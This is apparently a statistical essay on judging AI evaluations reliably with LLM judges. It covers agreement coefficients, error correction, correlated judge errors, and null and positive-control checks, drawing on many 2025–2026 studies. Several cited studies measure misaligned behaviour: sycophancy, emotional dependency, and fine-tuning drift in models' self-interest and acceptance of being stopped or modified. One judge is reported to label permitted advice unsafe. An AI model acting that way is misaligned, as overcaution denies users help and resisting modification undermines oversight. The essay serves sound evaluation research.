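Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) described this problem in *High Agreement but Low Kappa*, a paper on the reliability of medical judgements. Their first paradox is that correcting for chance can turn high raw agreement into a low kappa when chance agreement is high. The second is that two raters who use the categories at different rates can get a higher kappa than two who use them at similar rates. Suppose two calls agree on 60 of 100 answers and the first call flags 60. Kappa is 0.13 if the second call flags 70, but 0.26 if it flags only 30, half as many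 as the first.

In a companion paper, Cicchetti and Feinstein recommended reporting agreement on yes and on no separately. Agreement on yes is twice the number of answers that both calls labelled yes, divided by the total number of yes labels from both calls. In the rare-behaviour example that is 4/10, or 40%, while agreement on no is 97%. The judge is therefore consistent when it labels an answer no, but not when it labels one yes. Kappa is also very imprecise here because so few answers received a yes. The same approximate formula gives an interval from below zero to about 0.86.

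High raw agreement is therefore hard to interpret without the rate of the behaviour. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared judge models with human annotators on 200 runs of coding agents, programs that edit and execute code on their own. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the human label in 98% of runs on whether an agent had made needless changes to its computing environment. Kappa would be 0.89 if the model and the humans had each flagged 10% of the runs, but 0.49 if each had flagged 2%.

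The problem matters for comparing prompting methods because a successful method makes the behaviour rarer. Suppose method B had cut sycophancy to 5%, while A stayed at 30%, and the two calls still disagreed on 7.5% of the answers under each method. Kappa would be 0.82 for A's answers and 0.21 for B's, even though the calls disagreed equally often for both. A researcher who saw only the kappas might conclude that the judge was less consistent on B's answers.

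### The case for AC1 and against it

Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For yes/no labels, its chance agreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of yeses. The argument for AC1 is that raters guess only on hard cases, so most of their agreement on easy cases is not luck. In the rare-behaviour example, many of the 92 double noes are probably easy cases, where the answer plainly doesn't show the behaviour. For the whole example, chance agreement is 90.5% under kappa but 9.5% under AC1, which gives an AC1 of 0.93.

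| | Running example | Rare behaviour | Balanced behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 92.5% | 94% | 94% |
| Kappa | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| AC1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Agreement on yes | 86% | 40% | 94% |
| Agreement on no | 95% | 97% | 94% |

The main objection to AC1 is that it can be high when the judge detects nothing. If a judge ignores the answers and flags a random 5% on each call, the two calls will agree on about 90.5% of the answers. Kappa is 0, as it should be for unrelated labels, but AC1 is about 0.90. AC1 also rises from 0.88 in the balanced example to 0.93 in the rare one, although in the rare example both calls flagged only 2 of the 8 answers that either flagged.

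A high AC1 shows that a judge's labels are mostly stable, but not that the judge consistently recognises a rare behaviour, which is usually what a behavioural evaluation needs. Kappa comes closer to measuring this, but it needs more yes labels than a small evaluation may contain. The two-by-two table of counts is more informative than either coefficient, and a reader can calculate both from it.

*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) reports several of these measures for the same labels. The paper studies goal displacement, in which a chatbot offers reassurance in place of the practical help a user asked for. Ariel and Laban scored 4,134 answers from 18 target models on a scale of 0 to 3 by mentally deleting the purely supportive sentences and checking whether what remained was still a complete reply. They counted a score of 2 or more as displacement. The coefficients work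 the same way for judge calls, although these raters were human.

| Measure | Value for the two authors |
|---|---|
| Same score from 0 to 3 | 81.1% |
| Scores within one point | 98.2% |
| Weighted kappa on the scores | 0.76 |
| Raw agreement on yes/no | 91.7% |
| Kappa on yes/no | about 0.59 |
| AC1 on yes/no | 0.90 |

The paper does not report raw agreement or kappa on the yes/no labels, but they can be calculated from its published rates. Both authors flagged 7.2% of the answers and at least one flagged 15.5%, so they disagreed on 8.3%. Their agreement on yes labels was only about 63%, which AC1 alone would not show.

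Ariel and Laban also had a subset of 191 answers in which about half showed displacement. The two authors' weighted kappa was 0.82 on this subset and 0.76 on the full set. They attribute the difference to how rare displacement is in the full set, though the subset's answers may also have been easier to score.

### Raw agreement and kappa for 21 judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared raw agreement with kappa on a much larger scale, using about 541,000 judgements from 21 judge models, from nine providers, on three sets of questions. One set, MT-Bench, had 2,391 comparisons between two chatbot answers, each labelled by human experts as a win for one answer or a tie. On this set, every model's kappa with the experts was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points below its raw agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the experts 84.9% of the time, but its kappa, the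 highest of any model, was only 0.51.

Chance agreement can explain only a small part of this gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. If three labels were equally common, unrelated raters would agree a third of the time, and 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, a drop of only 7 points. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from pairs that the experts called ties, which the raw figure leaves out and kappa appears to include. At the same level of chance agreement, a kappa of 0.48, typical of the better judges, corresponds to raw agreement on about 65% of all pairs.

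The results on RewardBench, where one answer is always better, fit this explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 95.6% and a kappa of 0.90, close to the 0.91 expected if chance agreement were 50%. The average gap between raw agreement and kappa across judges was about 10 points. Kappa should be reported beside raw agreement, as Norman and colleagues recommend, but both figures should cover the same items.

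The study also shows that kappa depends heavily on the material being judged. Llama 3.3 70B reached 0.77 on RewardBench, 0.47 on MT-Bench and 0.28 on JudgeBench, a harder set of 350 items with objectively correct labels. It ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. A researcher therefore can't assume that a published kappa will hold for a new evaluation, even with the same judge model.

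### Range restriction

The correlation between two sets of scores also depends on how much the true scores vary. In a group of similar conversations, the true scores vary less but the judges' noise stays the same, so the correlation falls. Statisticians call this range restriction. Suppose two judges score conversations whose true scores have a variance of 4, and each judge's noise has a variance of 1. Their scores will correlate at 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80. Among conversations with a single target model, the variance of the true scores might be only 0.9. The correlation would then be 0.9/1.9, or 0.47, even though both judges were as accurate as before.

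Those invented variances give the same correlations that *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) reports from a real evaluation. The benchmark measures whether a chatbot encourages users to treat it as a friend, a partner or a substitute for other people. A language model played four different users, who either grew more attached to the chatbot over up to 12 turns or, in a control condition, did not. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, scored every reply from 0 to 3 on seven signals, such as accepting the idea that the chatbot has feelings.

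Across all 800 conversations with eight target models, the rank correlation between the judges' overall scores was 0.80. Within a single target model, it averaged 0.47 and ranged from 0.17 to 0.82. The correlation was highest for the target models whose scores varied most. It was 0.82 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.28 for Claude Haiku 4.5, even though the judges' scores differed more on Gemini (0.74 points on average) than on Claude Haiku (0.56 points). Nearly all of Claude Haiku's conversations scored low, so the judges had little real difference to rank.

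The lower correlation is the relevant one for testing whether escalation changes a target model's behaviour, because each test compares conversations with the same target model. The pooled correlation mainly reflects both judges' ability to tell a very accommodating chatbot from a reserved one. Similarly, agreement figures from a benchmark with many different models will usually overstate the judge's reliability for comparing prompting methods on one target model.

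In addition to the range restriction, the judges differed in how often they gave each score. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a 0 to 52.4% of the replies, but GPT-5.2 gave a 0 to only 8.9% and most often gave a 1. This difference hardly affects a rank correlation, but it changed the results. Singh and colleagues had planned 24 tests of whether one kind of escalation raised the matching score of one target model. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, 22 were significant, but with GPT-5.2 only 12 were. The conclusions differed between judges on 10 of the 24 tests, and in 7 the estimated effects had opposite signs.

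Singh and colleagues trace the difference to the judge instructions. One clause told the judges to score routine empathy towards a distressed user as 1 instead of 0, but only for signals of dependency. GPT-5.2 seems to have applied it to all seven signals, which raised the scores of the control conversations and left less room for escalation to raise them further. The judges still ranked the target models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But the highest-scoring model had 7.1 times the score of the lowest with one judge and 2.4 times with the other. A high rank correlation is therefore better evidence for the order of the models than for the size of an effect. An intraclass correlation for absolute agreement would have been a better check on effect size.

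### What "substantial" agreement means

Researchers often describe agreement coefficients in words. The most common scheme comes from Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and 0.81 to 1.00 "almost perfect". They acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary, and no theorem or experiment shows that an evaluation becomes trustworthy at 0.61.

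The labels also don't show which coefficient was used. Ariel and Laban's two raters have moderate agreement by kappa on yes/no labels, substantial agreement by weighted kappa on the scores, and almost perfect agreement if the scheme is applied to AC1. The running example's kappa of 0.81 is just inside the top category, but the lower end of its interval is well inside the category below.

Fixed cut-offs have the same weakness. Before their main experiment, Singh and colleagues decided to drop any signal on which the judges' rank correlation was below 0.5, and they used a pilot to choose the signals. In the full data, two of the chosen signals had correlations of 0.49 and 0.48. They still used both and reported the shortfall, which is reasonable because a signal at 0.49 is hardly worse than one at 0.51.

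The level of agreement needed depends on the comparison. In the running example, the 5-point difference between A and B would be smaller than its standard error even if there were no call noise. The same kappa would not prevent an evaluation from detecting a 40-point difference.

### Two calls to one model or one call to each of two

An agreement coefficient is calculated the same way whether the two labels come from one judge model or two, but it measures something different in each case. Two identical calls to one model share its persistent error, so their agreement indicates how much the labels would change if the researcher repeated the call. Agreement between two models also reflects differences in how they interpret the behaviour and the scale, so it indicates how much the labels would change with another judge.

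Two calls to the same model can correlate much more strongly than calls to two different models. Suppose the true scores have a variance of 6, the persistent error 3 and the call noise 1, and the three are unrelated. Two calls to the same model share the true scores and the persistent error, so they correlate at (6 + 3)/10, or 0.90. Two models with equally large but unrelated persistent errors share only the true scores, so they correlate at 6/10, or 0.60. If half the variance of their persistent errors came from a mistake that both make, the correlation would be (6 + 1.5)/10, or 0.75, so agreement between models can also come partly from shared mistakes.

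Published coefficients show a similar contrast, although they come from different tasks. Norman and colleagues repeated the same comparisons three to five times with 17 of their judges, at temperature zero and without stored replies. Alpha between the repeats ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 on MT-Bench and averaged 0.94. Ariel and Laban had two models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2, judge their answers and found a weighted kappa of 0.61 for displacement. The two models agreed better, at 0.86, on the more concrete question of whether a reply acknowledged a practical obstacle to the user's plan.

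Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge in Norman and colleagues' study, with an alpha of 0.99 between repeats on MT-Bench, but it also had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges. Swapping the order of the two answers changed 37% of its verdicts on JudgeBench.

A researcher who calls one judge model twice should therefore describe the result as test-retest agreement. "Inter-judge agreement" would suggest that a second judge had confirmed the labels.

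## Can two agreeing verdicts both be wrong?

Yes, because two calls to the same judge model share its persistent errors, so a mistake on the first call will often recur on the second. Finding such mistakes requires labels from another source, usually human readers.

In the running example, about 6 of the 74 agreements could be on the wrong label. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, both lower than the 95% assumed earlier, and the two calls disagree on 7.5% of both the sycophantic and the non-sycophantic answers. These rates fit the observed counts if about 19 of the 80 answers are truly sycophantic. Both calls would then correctly return yes for about 15 of those 19. They would also both wrongly return yes for about 4 of the other 61 answers, and both wrongly return no for about 2 of the 19.

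In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) found a much larger gap between consistency and accuracy. Nine people and two small judge models scored 300 answers from GPT-2, an old and weak model, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each judge scored every answer three times. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers and Qwen2.5 7B for 92.3%, but their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.275 and 0.340. Unreliable human scores can't explain this, because the nine people's scores correlated with each other at 0.967 on average. Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average.

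Larger judges with a clearer task do better. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) had 54 judge models compare 1,994 answers with reference answers. It averaged two calls to each model, with the answer and the reference in opposite orders. For 36 of the judges, the averages correlated at 0.80 or more with the scores of three human experts. Of these, 27 agreed with the individual experts about as closely as the experts agreed with one another, or more closely. The other nine matched the experts' actual scores less closely. Repeated calls can agree closely whether a judge is like Tiwari's or like Han's, so high agreement doesn't show which kind a researcher has.

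### Estimating sensitivity and specificity

A researcher can measure a judge's accuracy by having people label a sample of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The researcher then compares the verdicts with these labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

Suppose people label 50 answers and find that 12 are sycophantic and 38 are not. If the judge flagged 10 of the 12, its estimated sensitivity is 83%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to 95%. If it cleared 34 of the 38, its estimated specificity is 89%, with an interval from about 76% to 96%. The sensitivity interval is wide because only 12 of the 50 labels contribute to it. If the behaviour occurred in 5% of answers, 50 labels would include only two or three cases, too few for a useful estimate of sensitivity.

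The researcher should choose which answers to label without regard to the judge's verdicts, or weight the labels to correct for selecting by verdict. If the researcher labelled only flagged answers to find more cases, the sample would contain none that the judge missed, and the judge's sensitivity would appear to be 100%.

The labels must also be independent of the judge's biases. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) points out that if the labeller shares those biases, the estimate of judge error will be wrong with no sign of a problem. This is a reason not to replace the human labels with those of a stronger language model.

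### Equal judge error shrinks a difference

The share of answers that the judge flags includes the sycophantic answers it catches and the other answers it flags by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the true rates of sycophancy are 30% under method A and 25% under method B. With a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, the judge will on average flag 32.5% of the answers under A (25.5% correctly and 7% by mistake) and 28.75% of those under B. The true difference is 5 points, but the expected measured difference is 3.75 points.

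Subtracting the equation for B from the equation for A gives the general rule:

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

The factor in brackets is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Here it is 0.85 + 0.90 − 1, or 0.75, so the judge's errors shrink any difference by a quarter.

Both observed rates in this example are too high even though the difference between them is too small. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates rates below a certain point and understates rates above it. With the judge's error rates in this example, that point is 40%.

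*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies the same reasoning to changes in software products. If the judge is equally accurate on the old and new versions, its errors only rescale the effect. As long as J is above zero, they don't, on average, create a difference where none exists or reverse a real one, but they do make a real difference harder to detect.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

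If the researcher knows the sensitivity and specificity, they can solve the equation for the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the running example, the first judge call flagged 30% of A's answers and 25% of B's. The corrected rates are (0.30 − 0.10)/0.75 = 26.7% for A and (0.25 − 0.10)/0.75 = 20% for B. The correction increases the difference from 5 to 6.7 percentage points.

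The correction gives a better estimate of the size of the difference, but it also increases the standard error in proportion to the difference, from 7.0 to 9.3 points for the standard error. The corrected difference is therefore no closer to being significant.

The sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, which adds more uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give this formula for the variance of a corrected rate:

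variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + t² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate among n judged answers, t is the corrected rate, Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of human-labelled answers that do and do not show the behaviour. The standard error of A's rate is 7.2 points before correction. After correction, it would be 9.7 points if the sensitivity and specificity were known exactly, and it is 11.4 points if they are estimated from 12 sycophantic and 38 other answers.

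More judge verdicts reduce only the first term in the brackets. Lee and colleagues consider a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity that flags 30% of the answers. They calculate that getting a 95% interval less than 10 points wide takes about 200 human labels, even with unlimited judge verdicts.

Resampling can also account for the uncertainty in the sensitivity and specificity. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to decide whether pairs of items from scientific peer reviews were similar. Against human labels, its sensitivity was 61 out of 70 and its specificity was 91 out of 94. The analysis redrew the scientific papers, the sensitivity and the specificity 10,000 times, so the final intervals reflected the uncertainty in all three.

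*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds this uncertainty into a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. Suppose the limit is 25%, and the judge again has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%. It would flag 28.75% of the answers from a model exactly at the limit. With 10,000 judged answers and known error rates, a model would pass if the judge flagged less than 28.0%. If the error rates are estimated from 100 human labels, 25 of them failures, the threshold falls to 23.5%. A model would then need a true failure rate of about 18%, instead of 24%, to have an even chance of passing. Feng and colleagues call this loss the "Oracle Gap".

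The correction fails when the judge flags too few answers. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged nothing in a batch of conversations with a customer-facing agent, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When nothing is flagged, the formula gives a rate of zero or below, whatever the true rate. With a specificity of 90%, this happens whenever the judge flags 10% of the answers or fewer, because false alarms alone could explain that many flags. A small evaluation can easily fall to that level by chance if a prompting method makes the behaviour rare.

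### How many human labels a judge can save

Since the correction requires human labels, the researcher could estimate the rate from those labels alone. A judge is worth adding only if it makes the estimate more precise.

Suppose the true rate is 25% and the researcher has 50 human labels and unlimited verdicts from the judge in the running example. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the Rogan-Gladen estimate would be as precise as an estimate from 53 human labels alone. When they tested seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two chatbots' answers, none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

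Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the labels. It takes the average judge verdict over all the answers and adds the average difference, human label minus judge verdict, on the labelled ones. A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found it more precise than the Rogan-Gladen estimator. Rogan-Gladen has the advantage of still working if the behaviour is more common in the labelled answers than in the rest, provided the judge's error rates are the same in both.

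In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved that any such method can multiply the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. They also showed that r² is at most one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, so such a judge can at best halve the number of human labels required.

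Their experiments mostly showed smaller savings. On multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Savings can exceed the limit when judging is much easier than the task itself, or when there is enough data to train a specialised evaluator.

Detecting sycophancy may be easier than avoiding it, and the limit does not strictly apply in the running example. With a true sycophancy rate of 25%, the judge labels 89% of the answers correctly, while the target model avoids sycophancy on 75% of the prompts. The formula gives a factor of 2.06, so 50 human labels could be worth about 103. If a better prompting method reduced the rate to 5%, the target model would avoid sycophancy on 95% of the prompts, which is higher than the judge's accuracy. The factor would then fall to 1.29, and the same 50 labels would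 be worth about 65.

These figures assume unlimited judged answers, but the running example has only 80, so it may be simplest for people to label them all. That would remove the judge's errors from the comparison.

### When the judge errs differently under A and B

So far, we have assumed that the judge has the same error rates for both prompting methods. But a prompting method can also change the length, tone or vocabulary of the answers, which can affect the judge's accuracy.

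Method B asks the target model to correct the user's mistakes. The model might start using phrases such as "I would push back on that" even in answers that go on to accept the user's claim. A judge that relies on such phrases would miss more of the sycophantic answers under B and wrongly flag fewer of the others. Suppose its sensitivity falls from 85% to 65% and its specificity rises from 90% to 95%. The table shows the average results with equal and unequal errors:

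| Judge's error rates | True rate, A | True rate, B | Observed rate, A | Observed rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for A and B | 30% | 25% | 32.5% | 28.75% |
| Different for B | 30% | 30% | 32.5% | 23% |
| Different for B | 30% | 35% | 32.5% | 26% |

In the middle row, B appears to reduce sycophancy by 9.5 points although it has no effect. In the bottom row, B increases sycophancy by 5 points but appears to reduce it by 6.5.

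A larger evaluation would make the false result more convincing. With 40 prompts, an apparent improvement of 6.5 points is about the size of its standard error, so the researcher would probably call it inconclusive. With 4,000 prompts, the standard error would be about 0.7 points, and the same false improvement would be highly significant. Schultzberg writes that more tasks "merely make the biased estimate more precise". Calling the judge twice doesn't remove the bias either, because both calls respond to the same phrases.

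Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions with known answers, and Mistral Large judged whether their answers were correct. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's marks put it 12.7 points behind. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's.

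Correcting both models with the same sensitivity and specificity made the error worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections for each model gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, which is too wide to be useful. PPI++ with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, about three times the true difference.

Fiedler therefore recommends estimating J separately for each condition and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. A clear difference is a warning against using one correction for both conditions, but the lack of one is weak reassurance, especially in a small study. With 50 human labels per prompting method, the interval would extend about 0.32 either side of the estimated difference, so the check would usually miss a difference of 0.15, as in the table's example (0.75 for A and 0.60 for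 B). On Fiedler's mathematics questions, neither judge's J differed clearly between the two models, yet both judges' scores showed a significant gap of about 4 points in Qwen's favour when the models were almost exactly equal.

High overall agreement with human labels does not rule out the problem. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with the true labels on 85% of answers can overstate or understate a rate by up to 15 percentage points. If the judge has 85% agreement under each method but overstates A's rate and understates B's by 15 points, the difference will be wrong by 30 points.

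Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested how much judges respond to style. They had a language model rewrite 300 answers to requests for advice or decisions on matters such as credit and hiring. It rewrote each answer in ten ways, keeping the facts and the overall assessment but changing features such as formality, confidence, structure and length.

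Gemini 2.5 Flash gave matching safety verdicts on different versions of an answer 78% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 85% of the time. The other four judges matched at least 97% of the time, partly because they called nearly every answer safe. Some rewrites made an endorsement stronger or weaker, which might justify a different verdict. The experiment also doesn't show that one style consistently received better verdicts, the pattern that would bias a comparison. Given these results, though, a researcher can't assume that a judge's verdicts depend only on content.

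The most direct check is to have people label both methods' answers to the same prompts, without knowing which method produced which answer. The researcher can then compare the difference between the methods in the human labels with the difference in the judge's verdicts. Labelling only method A's answers would not show whether the judge treats method B's differently.

### Does a judge from another model family help?

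Sending the second call to a model from another developer exposes some mistakes as disagreements that a person can review, because the two models don't share every error. It can also reduce the effect of a judge favouring models from its own developer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer.

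How much a second family helps depends on how often both judges are wrong about the same answer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this in terms of the two error rates, e₁ and e₂, and the correlation r between the errors:

share wrong for both = e₁e₂ + r × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

Suppose each judge wrongly flags 10% of the non-sycophantic answers. If their errors were independent, both would flag only 1% of these answers. For the two identical calls in the running example, the figure is about 6.3%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.58.

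Gorbett and colleagues measured such correlations for 15 openly available models judging whether simple claims were true. They trained classifiers to read each verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one type of classifier, the errors of two models from the same family correlated at 0.36 on average, and those of two models from different families at 0.26. If these figures applied to the running example, two judges from the same family would both wrongly flag about 4.2% of the non-sycophantic answers, and two from different families about 3.3%. Both rates are lower than the 6.3% for two identical calls.

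The second judge's accuracy can matter more than its family. If the judge from the other family wrongly flagged 20% of the non-sycophantic answers instead of 10%, the shared errors would rise from 3.3% to 5.1%, and most of the benefit of using a different family would disappear. Gorbett and colleagues found the same pattern. In pairs from different families, both judges accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% in pairs from the same family. With another type of classifier, the different-family pairs did slightly worse than the same-family pairs. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

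Other studies find that models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers, so replacing both judges with more accurate ones may increase the share of their errors that they have in common. In Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected.

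Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested judges with very different designs. They scored about 5,000 items with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers, and with language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with 50% expected if the errors were independent.

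On every set of items with graded scales, the judges also agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch note that this could be because the human labels are unreliable or because the judges share a habit of scoring more strictly. On most of these sets, Jev and the language models gave lower scores than the human raters. Under either explanation, agreement among the judges would be a poor guide to how people would score the answers.

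Judges from different families can also disagree about what they are measuring. Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked six judge models whether answers were safe. On questions about violence, extremism and crime, the judges agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60. On the advice and decision requests, alpha was −0.04, no better than chance, although raw agreement was 74%. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of these answers unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot should not give such advice, while other judges accepted them. Averaging such verdicts mixes two definitions of safety, but the disagreement is useful because it shows that the judge instructions need to define safety more clearly.

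Panels do not always beat a single judge. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, had three judge models assess chatbot replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, using seven yes/no criteria developed with clinicians. Compared with labels agreed by two human raters, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.75, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi K2 0.56. The majority vote of the three reached 0.74, close to the best judge and well above the worst. Without human labels, a researcher would not know which judge was best, so a panel offers some protection against choosing a bad one.

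With two calls per answer, it is therefore usually better to call two accurate judges from different families once each than to call one judge twice. Human labels on answers from both prompting methods are still needed. If both judges score B's polite disagreement as real disagreement, they will agree on an improvement that did not happen.

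## How can an evaluation's smallest detectable difference be checked?

The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that an evaluation would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. It helps a reader judge whether a non-significant result means two prompting methods perform about equally well or only that the evaluation was too imprecise to tell them apart. A researcher can calculate it from the standard error, but the standard error may leave out important sources of error.

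Four checks on the whole evaluation show how far to trust the calculated smallest detectable difference. A null test compares a condition with a second sample of itself, so the true difference is zero. A positive control compares conditions that the researcher has made different, preferably by several graded amounts. A breakdown of the variation estimates how much of the noise comes from the judge and how much from the target model. If the evaluation detects no difference, an equivalence bound gives the largest difference compatible with the result.

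### Thirty questions and a known dose of bad advice

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used all four checks to find the smallest behavioural change a test can detect after fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new examples). The target models were Llama 3.1 8B, which answers directly, and Qwen3.5-9B, which can first write out its reasoning. Each fine-tuning set contained 6,000 medical questions with answers. Kaplan varied the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100% and used the 0% version as the baseline, to separate the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning itself.

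The main test measured self-interest, for example whether the model turns down resources or access that its task does not require. It had 30 questions, which Kaplan calls stems, each in six paraphrases. A second test of the same size measured whether the model accepts being stopped or modified, and a third had 35 harmful requests without paraphrases. Every model answered every item twice, and the judge, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled each answer as aligned or not.

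Answers to six paraphrases of one question tend to be similar, so they carry less information than answers to six different questions. Kaplan therefore calculated the confidence intervals by resampling whole questions. Treating every answer as independent would have understated the variance of some comparisons by a factor of up to three.

### The null test

Two samples from the same model differ only by chance, however biased the judge is. If the 95% intervals for the difference between them are correct, about 5% should exclude zero. Kaplan compared two such samples from each of 40 model configurations. The interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 for self-interest, 1 for accepting oversight and none for harmful requests. The self-interest rates of the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points.

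A null test can also expose faults in the procedure. An earlier study, Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), used a judge's ratings from 1 to 7 to test whether cheaper ways of running a model made its answers worse. One condition used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and the full model checks it. Under the strictest checking rule, the answers should be statistically identical to the full model's. During development, this condition revealed two defects that would otherwise have looked like differences in quality.

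In the final run, the same condition showed no difference for one target model but a loss of 0.14 points for the other (95% interval 0.01 to 0.27). The loss was concentrated in hard problems, where the answers were also about a third longer than the full model's. This suggests a real fault, although a single result like this could be a false alarm. Kaplan reported the loss but could not explain it.

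A null test has to include every difference between the conditions in the real comparison except the one being tested. In the fine-tuning study, some models ran on different servers, and the unmodified model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between servers. Two samples from one server would not reveal that variation. If a researcher collects method A's answers on Monday and method B's on Friday, the second sample of A should be collected on Friday.

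Passing the null test does not show that the judge treats both conditions alike, because both samples come from the same model. The judge's biases would cancel even if they differed between models. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel if they are the same before and after a change, and presents the null test as direct evidence. But the test cannot detect the problem described in the previous section, where method B's phrasing changes the judge's error rates.

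Kaplan's judge gave a label even to answers based on a misunderstanding of the question, a weakness that could affect models unequally. Excluding these answers removed 24% to 30% of the paired answers for Llama and 10% to 17% for Qwen with reasoning off. The main findings remained, but three marginal results were no longer significant.

### The positive control

A judge that labelled every answer as aligned would pass every null test, so the researcher also needs evidence that the evaluation detects real differences. In Kaplan's study, the harmful share of the training answers acts as a dose. The table shows the change in the rate of aligned self-interest answers from Qwen, in percentage points relative to the 0% version:

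| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |

With reasoning off, the drop was significant at doses of 50% and above but not at 25%. A single comparison with the 100% version would have shown only that the test could detect a drop of 43 points, which is little evidence that it could detect a drop of 5.

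With reasoning on, no drop was significant below 90%. Either an insensitive test or a dose that failed to change the answers could explain this, and Kaplan's other measurements support the second explanation. The same test could detect changes of about 3 points with reasoning on, and readings of the model's internal activity changed steadily with the dose. The fine-tuning had changed the model, but reasoning kept most of the change out of its answers. A positive control should therefore use the same settings as the comparison it supports.

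The expected size of a positive control may not carry over from another evaluation. In the earlier study, Kaplan used previous measurements to predict losses of 0.59 and 1.05 points for two ways of skipping part of a model's computation. The actual losses were 1.07 and 1.67 points. Their order was correct, but their sizes were not comparable with the previous measurements because the new run used random sampling and included harder problems.

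### How much of the variation comes from the judge

To measure call noise, Kaplan had the judge score 600 answers again, and 98.5% received the same label. Variation in the null test comes from this call noise and the randomness of the target model's answers, so subtracting the call noise leaves the target model's part. Any further variation in a real comparison comes from the effect differing between prompts.

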